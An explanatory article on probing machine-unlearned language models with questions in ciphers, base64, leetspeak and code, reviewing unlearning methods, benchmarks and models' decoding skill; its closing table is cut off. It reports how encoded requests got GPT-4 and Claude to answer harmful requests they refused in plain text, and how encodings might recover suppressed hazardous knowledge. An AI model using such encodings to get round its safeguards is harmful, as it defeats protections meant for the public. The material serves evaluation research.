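# Testing unlearned language models with questions in ciphers, base64 and code

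## What unlearning does and what an encoded question tests

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, stores its knowledge in its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can't look up a fact in the weights and delete it, because no fact has its own entry there. Instead, they train the model a little more, nearly always on plain prose, and then ask it questions in plain prose to check whether it still gives the answers. An encoded question tests for the same knowledge in altered text, such as a cipher or a spelling that replaces letters with digits. A correct answer suggests that the knowledge was never removed from the weights.

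Privacy was the first reason for unlearning. Language models memorise parts of their training text, including personal details, and can repeat them to anyone who asks. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) notes that data-protection law in the EU, the US and China now contains a right to be forgotten. The second reason was copyright. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. The third reason is dangerous material. A model trained on enough virology might help someone who is stuck trying to build a biological weapon.

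The clean remedy would be to remove the offending documents from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but hardly anyone can afford to. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU hours to train, while Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning run on it in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) took about one hour. For the largest models, one training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2027). Developers also can't always filter the data beforehand. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that models often acquire hazardous knowledge through web-scale training or through someone else's later training, where developers have little control over the data.

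Developers usually leave the knowledge in place and train the model to decline harmful questions, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round such training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning is safer because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it does not have. This argument holds only if unlearning has removed the knowledge.

### The forget set and the retain set

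Every unlearning method starts with a forget set, which holds examples of the knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. In the strict version of the problem, the forget set $F$ is part of the training data $D$, and the retain set is the rest, $D \setminus F$. The ideal result is then a model that behaves like one trained only on $D \setminus F$.

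A model of that second sort, never trained on the forget set, serves as a reference model because a model can score above zero on questions about facts that were not in its training data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured this with questions about invented authors. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 on word overlap with the correct answers before it was trained on any facts about those authors, and 0.98 afterward. An unlearned model that scores 0.36 may therefore retain nothing about them.

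In practice, someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song cannot say which of the documents, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token collection taught it the words. Jha, Allouah and colleagues take up this problem in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026). Developers who want to remove knowledge of bioweapons also have no exact list of documents, so they put together a sample of relevant papers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling such cases "unlearning". They would keep the word for the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, with the retrained model as the standard, and call the rest suppression, editing or obfuscation. Common usage has not followed them, but the distinction matters in practice because, without a reference model, a low score may show only that the model has stopped answering.

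### Three families of methods

The most direct approach lowers the probability that the model gives to the answers it should forget. Ordinary training uses gradient descent on the prediction error, which adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more likely. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set, making the correct token less likely, but it has no built-in stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a model under plain gradient ascent soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, because the updates stay at full strength even on answers the model has already lost.

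Their replacement, negative preference optimization or NPO, adds a brake. Write $r$ for the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the factor falls to about 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. The push fades as each answer goes. It also means that training loses interest in an answer once that answer is improbable, whatever else about it the weights still hold.

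Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes a text. At one chosen layer, let $h(x)$ be the activations of the model in training and $h_0(x)$ those of the original model. RMU minimises

$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2,$$

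where $x_f$ is forget-set text, $x_r$ is retain-set text, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term drags the activations for every forget-set text towards the same meaningless point, so that the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second holds everything else in place. Li and colleagues introduced the idea under the name CUT, with a direction computed from prompts about novices and experts in place of a random one. Their version cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, another small open model, on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

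Refusal training is simpler than either. The developer trains the model to answer questions from the forget set with replies such as "I do not know the answer." Maini and colleagues used a hundred wordings of that reply. They also trained on normal examples from the retain set so that the model would not start refusing everything.

### Four benchmarks

Most experiments on unlearned models use one of a few standard tests. Who's Harry Potter is the name of both a test and an unlearned model. Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama-2-7B to continue passages from the novels with generic words in place of words distinctive to the books, then scored its completions of 300 prompts about the books. TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers first teach a model all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Training a true reference model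 on only the remaining authors takes little compute.

WMDP is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, written by experts, about knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that could help an attacker. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which a model must forget 200 famous people. More than half of its 13,131 test questions are adversarial. These come in nine types, including role play, multiple choice and translation into French, German or Spanish, but none of the types encodes the question.

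### Suppression and removal

If a model no longer gives an answer, its weights may no longer hold the knowledge (removal), or they may still hold it but the model fails to produce it in some settings (suppression). Testers cannot distinguish the two with plain questions of the kind used in training.

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) defines the distinction mathematically. It treats a fact as a link between a subject and an object, such as the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach and his birthplace, Rantzau. The fact has been removed if the model is as uncertain about the birthplace as a model that was never trained on the fact. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and highest when it is spread evenly. A model that has learned a false answer on top of the true one is less uncertain than a model that was never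 trained on the fact, and it still has the old link. It may say Berlin when asked an open question about where Wattenbach was born, but it may well pick Rantzau when the options are Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin.

Sun and colleagues also count a refusal as a sign of success, arguing that a well-behaved model admits ignorance. This argument is weaker because, as Xu and colleagues state, refusal alone does not establish removal. In RWKU, Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions about a famous person. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4 out of 100, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences from Wikipedia fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions, and the fill-in-the-blank sentences were not similar enough to questions to trigger a refusal.

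The Harry Potter model's unlearning failed in a similar way. By its makers' measure, familiarity with the books had dropped by 77%. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked it trivia questions instead, and it did about as well as the original model. They suspected that the first measure overstated the unlearning because it scored familiarity by the names and terms that training had taught the model to avoid. Changing the wording does not always recover the knowledge, however. When they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still did much worse than the original, but the original did so poorly in those languages that the comparison is weak evidence.

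These experiments measured recovery on unlearned models but used only readable text, so it is an inference that a cipher could do what a blank or a trivia question did. Diamant and colleagues start from the premise that real unlearning leaves nothing for any technique to recover, so that a successful recovery proves the knowledge was only suppressed. Respelling a question cannot bring back knowledge that has left the weights, but it might bring back suppressed knowledge if the suppression depends on features of plain prose that the respelling removes. Maini and colleagues raised the general worry when they built TOFU that an unlearning method might change the model's output only on or near the questions it trained on.

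An encoded question has one advantage over many other probes, which is that it tells the model nothing new. If researchers train an unlearned model on a few thousand sentences from the Harry Potter novels and its knowledge returns, some of that knowledge may have come from the sentences. A question in cipher contains exactly what the plain question contains. Correct answers beyond what a reference model gets must therefore have come from the weights. (Whether a developer should count that as a failure depends on what the unlearning was for.)

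A correct answer to an encoded question is evidence that the model still has the knowledge, but a wrong answer doesn't show that unlearning removed it. The knowledge may be gone, it may be suppressed in a way that also covers the encoding, or the model may have been unable to read the question. Low scores under attack can also come from general damage to the model. When Diamant and colleagues tried several jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B after unlearning, the model trained with a simplified form of NPO went from 26% to 60% on hazardous biology questions, while the one trained with RMU went only from 25% to 28%. But the RMU model had also dropped from 60% to 40% on general knowledge, and from 100% to 26% on harmless questions close to the forbidden topic, so some of its resistance may come from a broader loss of ability in biology.

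### One question written three ways

Who are Harry Potter's two best friends? Llama-2-7B gives nearly all its probability to Ron or Hermione when it completes a sentence to that effect. After unlearning, the model of Eldan and Russinovich offered "a talking cat and a dragon". The same question could go to it in several forms:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Plain prose | `Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?` |
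| Leetspeak | `Wh0 4r3 H4rry P0tt3r'5 tw0 b35t fr13nd5?` |
| JSON record | `{"character": "Harry Potter", "relation": "best friend", "count": 2, "names": null}` |

The leetspeak version is an encoding, which rewrites text by a fixed, reversible rule. This rule replaces a with 4, e with 3, i with 1, o with 0 and s with 5, and reversing it recovers the plain question. Base64 and substitution ciphers are also encodings, but they are much harder to read at a glance. Base64 writes any data with 64 printable characters, and a substitution cipher swaps each letter for another.

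The JSON record differs from the prose in its format, the kind of text in which the question is set, but its words keep their normal spelling. JSON is a common notation for labelled data, and the empty field at the end prompts the model to fill in the names. Program code, tables and multiple choice are also formats. A question can change both format and spelling, as in a JSON record with its contents in leetspeak, but an experiment that makes both changes together cannot show which one brought an answer back.

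Encoding a question and changing its format also cause different problems. A model must decode an encoded question before it can answer, and a weak model may fail at that step for reasons unrelated to unlearning. A new format requires no decoding but may change how much the question reveals. Multiple choice, for example, lists the right answer among the options.

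## How language models read and write encoded text, and why stronger models do it better

Some encodings change the text only slightly, while others make it unrecognisable. Language models also have a difficulty that people don't, because they receive text as tokens rather than letters.

### One name in five encodings

Leetspeak changes the text the least. The rule used on the Harry Potter question turns "Harry" into `H4rry`. Leetspeak has no single rule, and some people also write 7 for t. Reversing the rule recovers the original text exactly only if that text contains none of the replacement digits. For example, "1997" would come back as "i997".

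A substitution cipher replaces every letter. ROT13 moves each one 13 places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so H becomes U and "Harry" becomes `Uneel`. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original. Atbash reverses the alphabet and gives `Sziib`. A general substitution can pair the letters in any order. If h goes to q, a to t, r to b and y to m, the name becomes `Qtbbm`. There are 26! such pairings, about $4 \times 10^{26}$, and only 25 of them are shifts like ROT13. All these ciphers preserve word lengths and repeated letters, such as the double r in "Harry", and codebreakers use these patterns as clues.

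Computers store text in bytes, which are units of eight binary digits (bits). An ordinary English letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte. Base64 splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits. Six bits can represent any number from 0 to 63, and each number has its own character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the ten digits for 52 to 61, + for 62 and / for 63.

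| Text | Bits in groups of six | Values | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Har` | 010010 000110 000101 110010 | 18, 6, 5, 50 | `SGFy` |
| `ry` | 011100 100111 100100 | 28, 39, 36 | `cnk=` |
| space + `Ha` | 001000 000100 100001 100001 | 8, 4, 33, 33 | `IEhh` |
| `rry` | 011100 100111 001001 111001 | 28, 39, 9, 57 | `cnJ5` |

The first two rows encode "Harry" on its own. Its five letters leave the second group one byte short, so base64 pads the bits with two zeros and adds an equals sign, which gives `SGFycnk=`. The last two rows encode the name with a space before it. The space moves every letter one place along in the groups of three, which gives `IEhhcnJ5`. Adding a comma before the space gives `LCBIYXJyeQ==`. The same name can therefore take three different forms within a longer text, and the characters at its edges also depend on the neighbouring words.

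### How a tokenizer cuts encoded text

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build one by finding the pairs of characters that occur together most often in a large sample of text, joining each pair into a single unit, and repeating the process with the new units until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up with a token of their own, while rare strings stay in fragments. Vocabularies differ, so the cuts below are only illustrative:

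| Version | String | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | `Harry` | `Harry` |
| Leetspeak | `H4rry` | `H` · `4` · `r` · `ry` |
| ROT13 | `Uneel` | `U` · `ne` · `el` |
| Base64 | `SGFycnk=` | `SG` · `Fy` · `cn` · `k` · `=` |

In the training data, the token for "Harry" appears many times near Ron, Hermione and Hogwarts, but `ne` followed by `el` almost never does. To use what it learned about Harry, the model has to recover the name from the fragments.

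The fragments also make the text longer. When Fang and Marks (2025) converted a model's written reasoning into ROT13 in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, it took up more tokens, so they cut each response off at 2,048 tokens.

A model also receives each token as a vocabulary entry with no spelling attached, so it has to learn the spelling from other text. Strong models have largely done so. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99% right. Knowing the position of each letter is harder. *CharBench* (2025) found that models do worse on questions about a character's position when the character is inside a longer token. Models need this kind of knowledge throughout a cipher task, because they have to convert each letter and keep the results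 in order.

### Decoding silently, in writing or with code

A model decodes silently when it turns encoded text into meaning within its activations, without writing down intermediate steps. Fang and Marks came closest to observing this directly. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, to write that reasoning in ROT13. They then applied the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and reads off the most likely token. While the model was writing a word in ROT13, the lens often showed the English word. The match was best around layer 58.

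The test questions needed two facts each. One asked for the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. It identified the right person in 73.5% of its ROT13 reasoning and the right state in 83.7%, so it could recall facts while writing in cipher. Fang and Marks acknowledge that their light fine-tuning may have preserved the model's English representations, and that a model that learned a cipher another way might work differently. If silent decoding ends in the ordinary representation of a name, suppression that acts on that representation could take effect again.

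*Base64Bench*, a benchmark from autumn 2025, had models encode and decode 1,700 strings, from common words to random keys, writing only the converted string and no intermediate steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the conversions exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, got 65.8%. The models wrote out the plain text, but they had to work out each piece of it in their activations.

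Writing out the decoding lets a model keep its intermediate results in the text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on seven-letter words in each of the 25 shift ciphers. When the prompt showed only an encoded word and its solution, GPT-4 got every word wrong for most of the shifts. When the prompt showed the decoding one letter per line (for `fgnl`, f to s, g to t, n to a, l to y), accuracy averaged 32%.

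GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers generally fell as the shift grew, but it rose again between 20 and 25, which would make sense if GPT-4 sometimes undid a shift of 25 by moving each letter forward one instead of back 25. Accuracy also jumped at 13, the most common shift in web text. It varied with the decoded word as well, from 26% for nonsense strings to 70% for common words such as "mariner". GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic but had trouble applying it to letters.

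By 2026, models could write out such steps without a worked example. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, sent several chatbots a ROT13 message that asked them to call the sender Christopher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model all did so. The DeepSeek model decoded the message letter by letter in its reasoning. It started with P, the 16th letter, added 13 to get 29, and subtracted 26 to get 3, which is C. A safety filter paused the chat with Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received only one message, so the test gives no success rate, but it shows that a filter can stop a harmless encoded question that the model might have decoded easily.

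A model that can run code doesn't need to do the conversion itself. It can copy the string into a short program that calls a widely available decoder, such as GNU's *basenc*, which encodes and decodes base64 according to a published standard. The program makes no mistakes at any length, though the model may still miscopy the string. The model then reads the decoded question as plain text, so suppression learned from prose is as likely to work as it is on any plain question.

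An experimenter who gives a model an encoded question and sees only the final answer can't tell how the model reached it. Some companies hide the model's reasoning, and some chat products run code automatically.

### Why writing an encoded answer is harder

Models can make mistakes when reading encoded text and still understand it, but when writing it they have to get every character right. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, checked model responses by hand and found that models often inferred what an encoded sentence meant after reconstructing only part of it. In a base64 answer, a wrong character damages one or two letters, but a missing one shifts everything after it and turns the rest of the text to nonsense.

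Training on next-word prediction also helps models decode text more than it helps them encode it. Decoding produces ordinary English, which a model already tends to write, while encoding produces strings like `Ubabyhyh` ("Honolulu" in ROT13), which it has probably almost never seen. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of normal sentences from ROT13 but correctly encoded only 21%. When the words were scrambled into unlikely sequences, it decoded 13% and encoded 11%, so decoding had almost no advantage once the plain text was hard to guess.

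A model that answers directly in cipher has to recall the fact, work out its spelling and convert the first letter before it writes anything. If the instructions also forbid plain text in its reasoning, it has to do all of this without writing out the steps.

Several capable models failed to produce legible ROT13 when Fang and Marks asked them to reason only in that cipher, even about questions as simple as "What is the capital of Hawaii?" Fang and Marks tried prompts with and without examples, including one that listed the letter pairs. The models that failed were Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, all with openly available weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answered correctly.

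*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 decoded 73% of ROT13 sentences with every character correct. The model could reason in English while decoding, which may account for much of the difference. Training can close the gap. Fang and Marks fine-tuned a model to write in ROT13 using 85,500 examples, which took about 25 hours on five graphics processors.

Most models in *Base64Bench* were also better at decoding than encoding, though Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 8B were exceptions. An experiment that requires encoded answers therefore usually demands more skill with the encoding than one that accepts plain answers, regardless of what the model knows about the subject.

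### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each character right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets a whole string of $n$ characters right with probability $p^n$. The question "Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?" is 40 characters long. At 98% accuracy per character, the model would get all 40 right about 45% of the time ($0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$). At 99.9% accuracy, it would do so about 96% of the time.

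The difference grows with length. The same two models would get 7% and 88% of 130-character strings right. Base64 makes text longer by turning every three characters into four, so a model would have to write 56 correct characters to encode the Harry Potter question. With 98% accuracy per character, it would succeed about a third of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy per character can therefore look like a sudden new ability when only perfect strings are counted as correct.

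The same formula can be used to estimate accuracy per character from accuracy per string. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters and perfectly encoded 42%. If its errors were independent, it got about 99.6% of characters right when decoding and 99.3% when encoding, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points per character was enough to produce the 16-point gap per string.

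Real errors are not independent, however. In tests by Li, Pei and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 decoded 47.6% of short texts, which averaged 70 characters. For longer texts, which averaged 182 characters, the formula predicts about 15%, but o1 decoded 34.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by less than one percentage point. These scores are averages over nine ciphers, and a model that decodes some ciphers reliably and others hardly at all loses less accuracy with length than the formula implies.

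When *Base64Bench* accepted strings that were at least 95% similar to the right answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 75.9% to 91.6%. A question with one wrong letter is usually still clear, unless the letter is in a name or a date. Li, Pei and colleagues found that both ordinary chat models and reasoning models often decoded names wrongly, and that accuracy fell sharply when the cipher changed numbers as well as letters.

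Models also replace unlikely words with likely ones. In a test by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own" and turned "otters" into "others". A sentence about the film scene in Indonesia came out as one about Indianapolis. Models would probably make the same mistake with the names of TOFU's invented authors, though none of these studies tested this. A model has seen those names only in the training that taught it about them, so it could easily turn a half-decoded name into a more familiar one. It would then answer a question about somebody else, which would look like successful unlearning unless the tester had checked the decoding separately.

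### Decoding accuracy from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, models could handle only a few familiar ciphers. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences in each shift cipher, naming the shift and supplying an example. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of sentences in ROT13 (a shift of 13) and none at any other shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% at a shift of one, 76% at three and about 50% at 13, but less than 3% at every other shift. It scored only 2% at a shift of two, although the method is the same as for one or three.

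A year later, Handa and colleagues tested four newer models on 50 encoded requests. The table shows the share that each decoded successfully:

| Encoding | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 100% | 86% | 78% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 92% | 92% | 72% | 6% |
| ROT13 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The order of difficulty is different for models than for people. Leetspeak is by far the easiest of the three encodings for people, but GPT-4o did slightly better on base64. ROT13 is a much simpler procedure than base64, yet three of the four models could not read it at all.

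The last column matters for unlearning because researchers have run many unlearning experiments on models of about that size, such as Llama-2-7B, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. If those models read ciphers as poorly as Llama 3.1 8B did, a tester can learn almost nothing from a wrong answer to a question in base64 or ROT13 about whether the knowledge is still there. Llama 3.1 8B had trouble with letters but could generally follow a key, since it decoded 90% when the cipher swapped whole words and the prompt listed the swaps.

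*CipherBank* set a harder test in 2025. It gave 18 models 262 texts, averaging 134 characters, in nine ciphers. These included the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword makes the shift change from letter to letter. The models received three solved examples but no explanation of the rule, and an answer counted only if every character matched.

| Model | ROT13 | Atbash | Vigenère | Average of nine ciphers |
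|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38.2% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.4% | 14.9% | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 58.8% | 0.4% | 25.9% |
| o1 | 59.9% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2% | 75.2% | 1.9% | 45.1% |

GPT-4o's 38% on ROT13 is far below the 98% that Handa and colleagues reported. The two tests differed in their texts, prompts and strictness of scoring, so decoding accuracy from one experiment doesn't carry over to another, even for the same model and cipher. Anyone testing an unlearned model with encoded questions needs to measure decoding accuracy on those questions.

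*Base64Bench* also excluded some of the strongest models of its time, Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, because they refused the task or set off safety filters too often. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the figures are best read as a record of which encodings were difficult and why, not as limits on what current models can do.

Random substitutions were still difficult in early 2026. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *RASHID*, took texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish and swapped each language's letters for one another by a secret rule. They asked GPT-5.1 to guess the language, work out the cipher, recover the text and translate it into English. On 150 texts, the recovered versions scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text. Random output scores about the same. For four of the five languages, the model guessed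 that the original was English.

This task was much harder than most testers would set for an unlearned model. GPT-5.1 had neither the key nor the name of the language, whereas a tester could put the key in the prompt. Bafna and colleagues suggest that a model might succeed with more text, better instructions or special training. Still, the result shows that skill with ROT13 and base64 may not extend to a cipher that is new to the model.

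### Why stronger models decode better

Models decode some encodings better than others partly because they saw more of them in training. Hartmann (2024), in *LLMs Understand Base64*, suggests that models learn base64 because web pages contain plenty of it, and understanding it helps them predict what comes next. ROT13 is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. In a large sample of web text, McCoy and colleagues found that letter shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common, and these were the only ones that GPT-4 could decode. Handa and colleagues saw the same pattern across other ciphers when they tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which decoded 45% of texts in common encodings, 25% in uncommon ones and 16% in newly invented ones.

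A model that has only memorised common examples will fail on unusual ones, and *Base64Bench* found signs of this in small models. They could convert common words, web addresses and error messages, but not random strings. Larger models could do both, which suggests that they had learned something closer to the actual procedure, since a model can't memorise random strings in advance. Even the larger models relied partly on context. When Handa and colleagues replaced the letters of their sentences with random ones, accuracy dropped by 23 percentage points on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25% when Li, Pei and colleagues added noise to 40 of their most predictable texts.

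Reasoning at length makes a model less dependent on having seen the cipher before. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, repeated their shift-cipher test with an early version of o1. When the plain text was ordinary English, it decoded a shift of 12 about as well as a shift of 13, although 13 is more than 100 times as common in web text. However, it used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer shift. Its accuracy still depended on how predictable the text was, ranging from 92% on the most predictable sentences to 47% on the least.

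DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because the company built V3 and the reasoning model R1 from the same base model. In *CipherBank*, R1 scored more than twice as high as V3 on ROT13 and almost four times as high on Atbash. But on text written backwards, R1 got 11% right and V3 got 28%. Li, Pei and colleagues suspect that reasoning models sometimes overanalyse easy ciphers. When they told the models which cipher to expect, R1 gained 32 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 5, so much of R1's difficulty had been in working out which cipher it was.

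Long reasoning is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for handling encoded text. QwQ-32B-Preview, a smaller reasoning model, averaged less than 1% on the nine ciphers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, came first. Working step by step involves many small conversions, so a model that often gets a single letter wrong will make many errors over a hundred letters.

Tools remove most of these differences. With a code interpreter, a model can decode base64 or any known shift at any length, as long as it recognises the encoding and copies the text correctly. McCoy and colleagues proposed running Python code as one way to free models from their bias towards likely text. Even when the key to a substitution cipher is unknown, a program with enough text can try many keys and keep those that make the text look more like English. By a standard estimate from information theory,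 about 28 letters are enough in principle, because identifying one of 26! keys takes about 88 bits of information and each letter of English provides roughly 3.2 bits. The question about Harry Potter's friends has 32 letters, but in practice a program would often need more because so short a text has few patterns to score.

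## Why suppression learned from plain prose may miss encoded questions

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from across the web and picks up English, facts about Harry Potter and some base64. Later, during unlearning, developers adjust its weights to suppress a fact, using a small set of examples in ordinary spelling. Those examples normally include no encoded questions, so suppression will work on encoded text only if it generalises from plain text.

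Let $q$ be a question in the forget set, $a$ its answer and $E$ an encoding such as ROT13. Gradient ascent and NPO lower $p(a \mid q)$, the probability of the plain answer after the plain question. A tester who uses encodings cares about three other probabilities:

$$p(a \mid E(q)), \qquad p(E(a) \mid q), \qquad p(E(a) \mid E(q)).$$

Unlearning trains the model to lower $p(a \mid q)$, the probability that it gives answer $a$ to a question $q$ in plain prose. The training objective does not include the probability of $a$ when the same question is written in a cipher, base64 or code. Those probabilities may fall too, because the model uses many of the same weights for all four forms of the question. They may also stay high, because developers try to change as little else in the model as they can.

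The examples are few and narrow. Questions about authors' names in TOFU mostly follow one pattern, "What is the full name of the author born in ...?" For WMDP, the researchers collected about 25,000 articles on dangerous topics, but unlearning with RMU used only the first 600. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that even fewer were needed, since a random 5% of a forget set worked about as well as the whole set, as long as training made more passes over it.

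Models learn to decode from much broader training. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) concludes from tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that models can decrypt only ciphers that occur in pretraining text. That rule is too strict for reasoning models, since o1 could work through letter shifts that are rare on the web. In either case, the ability to decode does not come from the forget set.

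### From refusals to unlearning

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this kind of gap "mismatched generalization", though it studies refusals rather than unlearning. Safety training uses less data than pretraining, and less varied data, so it doesn't cover all of a model's abilities. A model may therefore answer a harmful request that draws on one of the uncovered abilities, even if it refuses the same request in plain prose.

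Wei and colleagues used base64 as their main example. They sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in several forms and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 complied with 1 request in plain text, 2 when they asked for the answer in base64, 3 when they encoded the request, and 11 when they did both. For Claude v1.3 the counts were 0, 1, 0 and 12. The combination had a clear effect on both models. Wei and colleagues also conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but a difference of one request in 32 can't support that.

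GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to have this problem. When Wei and colleagues encoded both the request and the answer, 29 of its 32 replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read base64. Greater skill had therefore created a gap that the weaker model lacked, and they predicted that more gaps would appear as models improved. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same diagnosis of more recent safety training, which it describes as prone to overfitting to patterns in its training data.

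This does not apply directly to unlearning. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself, which refusal training leaves in place, so it might suppress answers to more forms of a question than refusal training does. But a forget set built from a few question templates is far narrower than the safety data behind a commercial chatbot, so the suppression might also generalize less. Which difference matters more depends on what triggers the suppression.

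### Four things that suppression can depend on

Suppose an unlearned model no longer names Harry Potter's two best friends when someone asks in plain English. The suppression might depend on the tokens of Harry's name, the sentence template, the model's internal representation of the fact, or the tokens of the answer. Each possibility leads to different predictions about encoded questions. These predictions are inferred from how the methods work and assume that the model can handle the encoding well.

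The suppression may be triggered by the tokens `Harry` and `Potter`, which a question in ROT13 doesn't contain. If so, a model that decodes the question without writing it out could answer as it did before unlearning. Encoding only the answer would not avoid the suppression, because the name would still be in the question. If the model wrote out the decoded question before answering, the name would be in its context and should trigger the suppression again.

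A template can include both the wording of the question and the usual opening of the answer. Encoding the question removes only its wording, so a model that began its reply with the usual opening might still fail to finish it. Encoding the answer removes that opening. If the model writes out the decoded question, the original wording returns, but in the model's reply rather than in the user's message, where it appeared during training. Suppression tied to the template might therefore return only partly.

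The internal representation is the pattern of activations through which the model connects Harry with Ron and Hermione. If unlearning disrupted that pattern, the spelling of the question should matter little, because a decoded question leads to the same pattern. But this depends on the model decoding the question early enough. RMU's loss is computed from the activations of one chosen layer, so its training cannot change any layer after that one. If a model works out that `Uneel` means Harry only in a later layer, everything it needs from there on to recall Harry's friends will be intact.

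If suppression depends on the answer's tokens, it should hold even when the question is encoded. It would be weaker when the answer is encoded. "Ron" is `Eba` in ROT13 and `Um9u` in base64, and unlearning never lowered the probability of either string.

| Suppression depends on | Encoded question, plain answer | Plain question, encoded answer | Encoded question, decoded in writing first |
|---|---|---|---|
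| Tokens of the name | Fails | Holds | Returns |
| Sentence template | Weakens | Weakens | Returns at least in part |
| Internal representation | Holds if decoding happens early enough | Holds | Holds |
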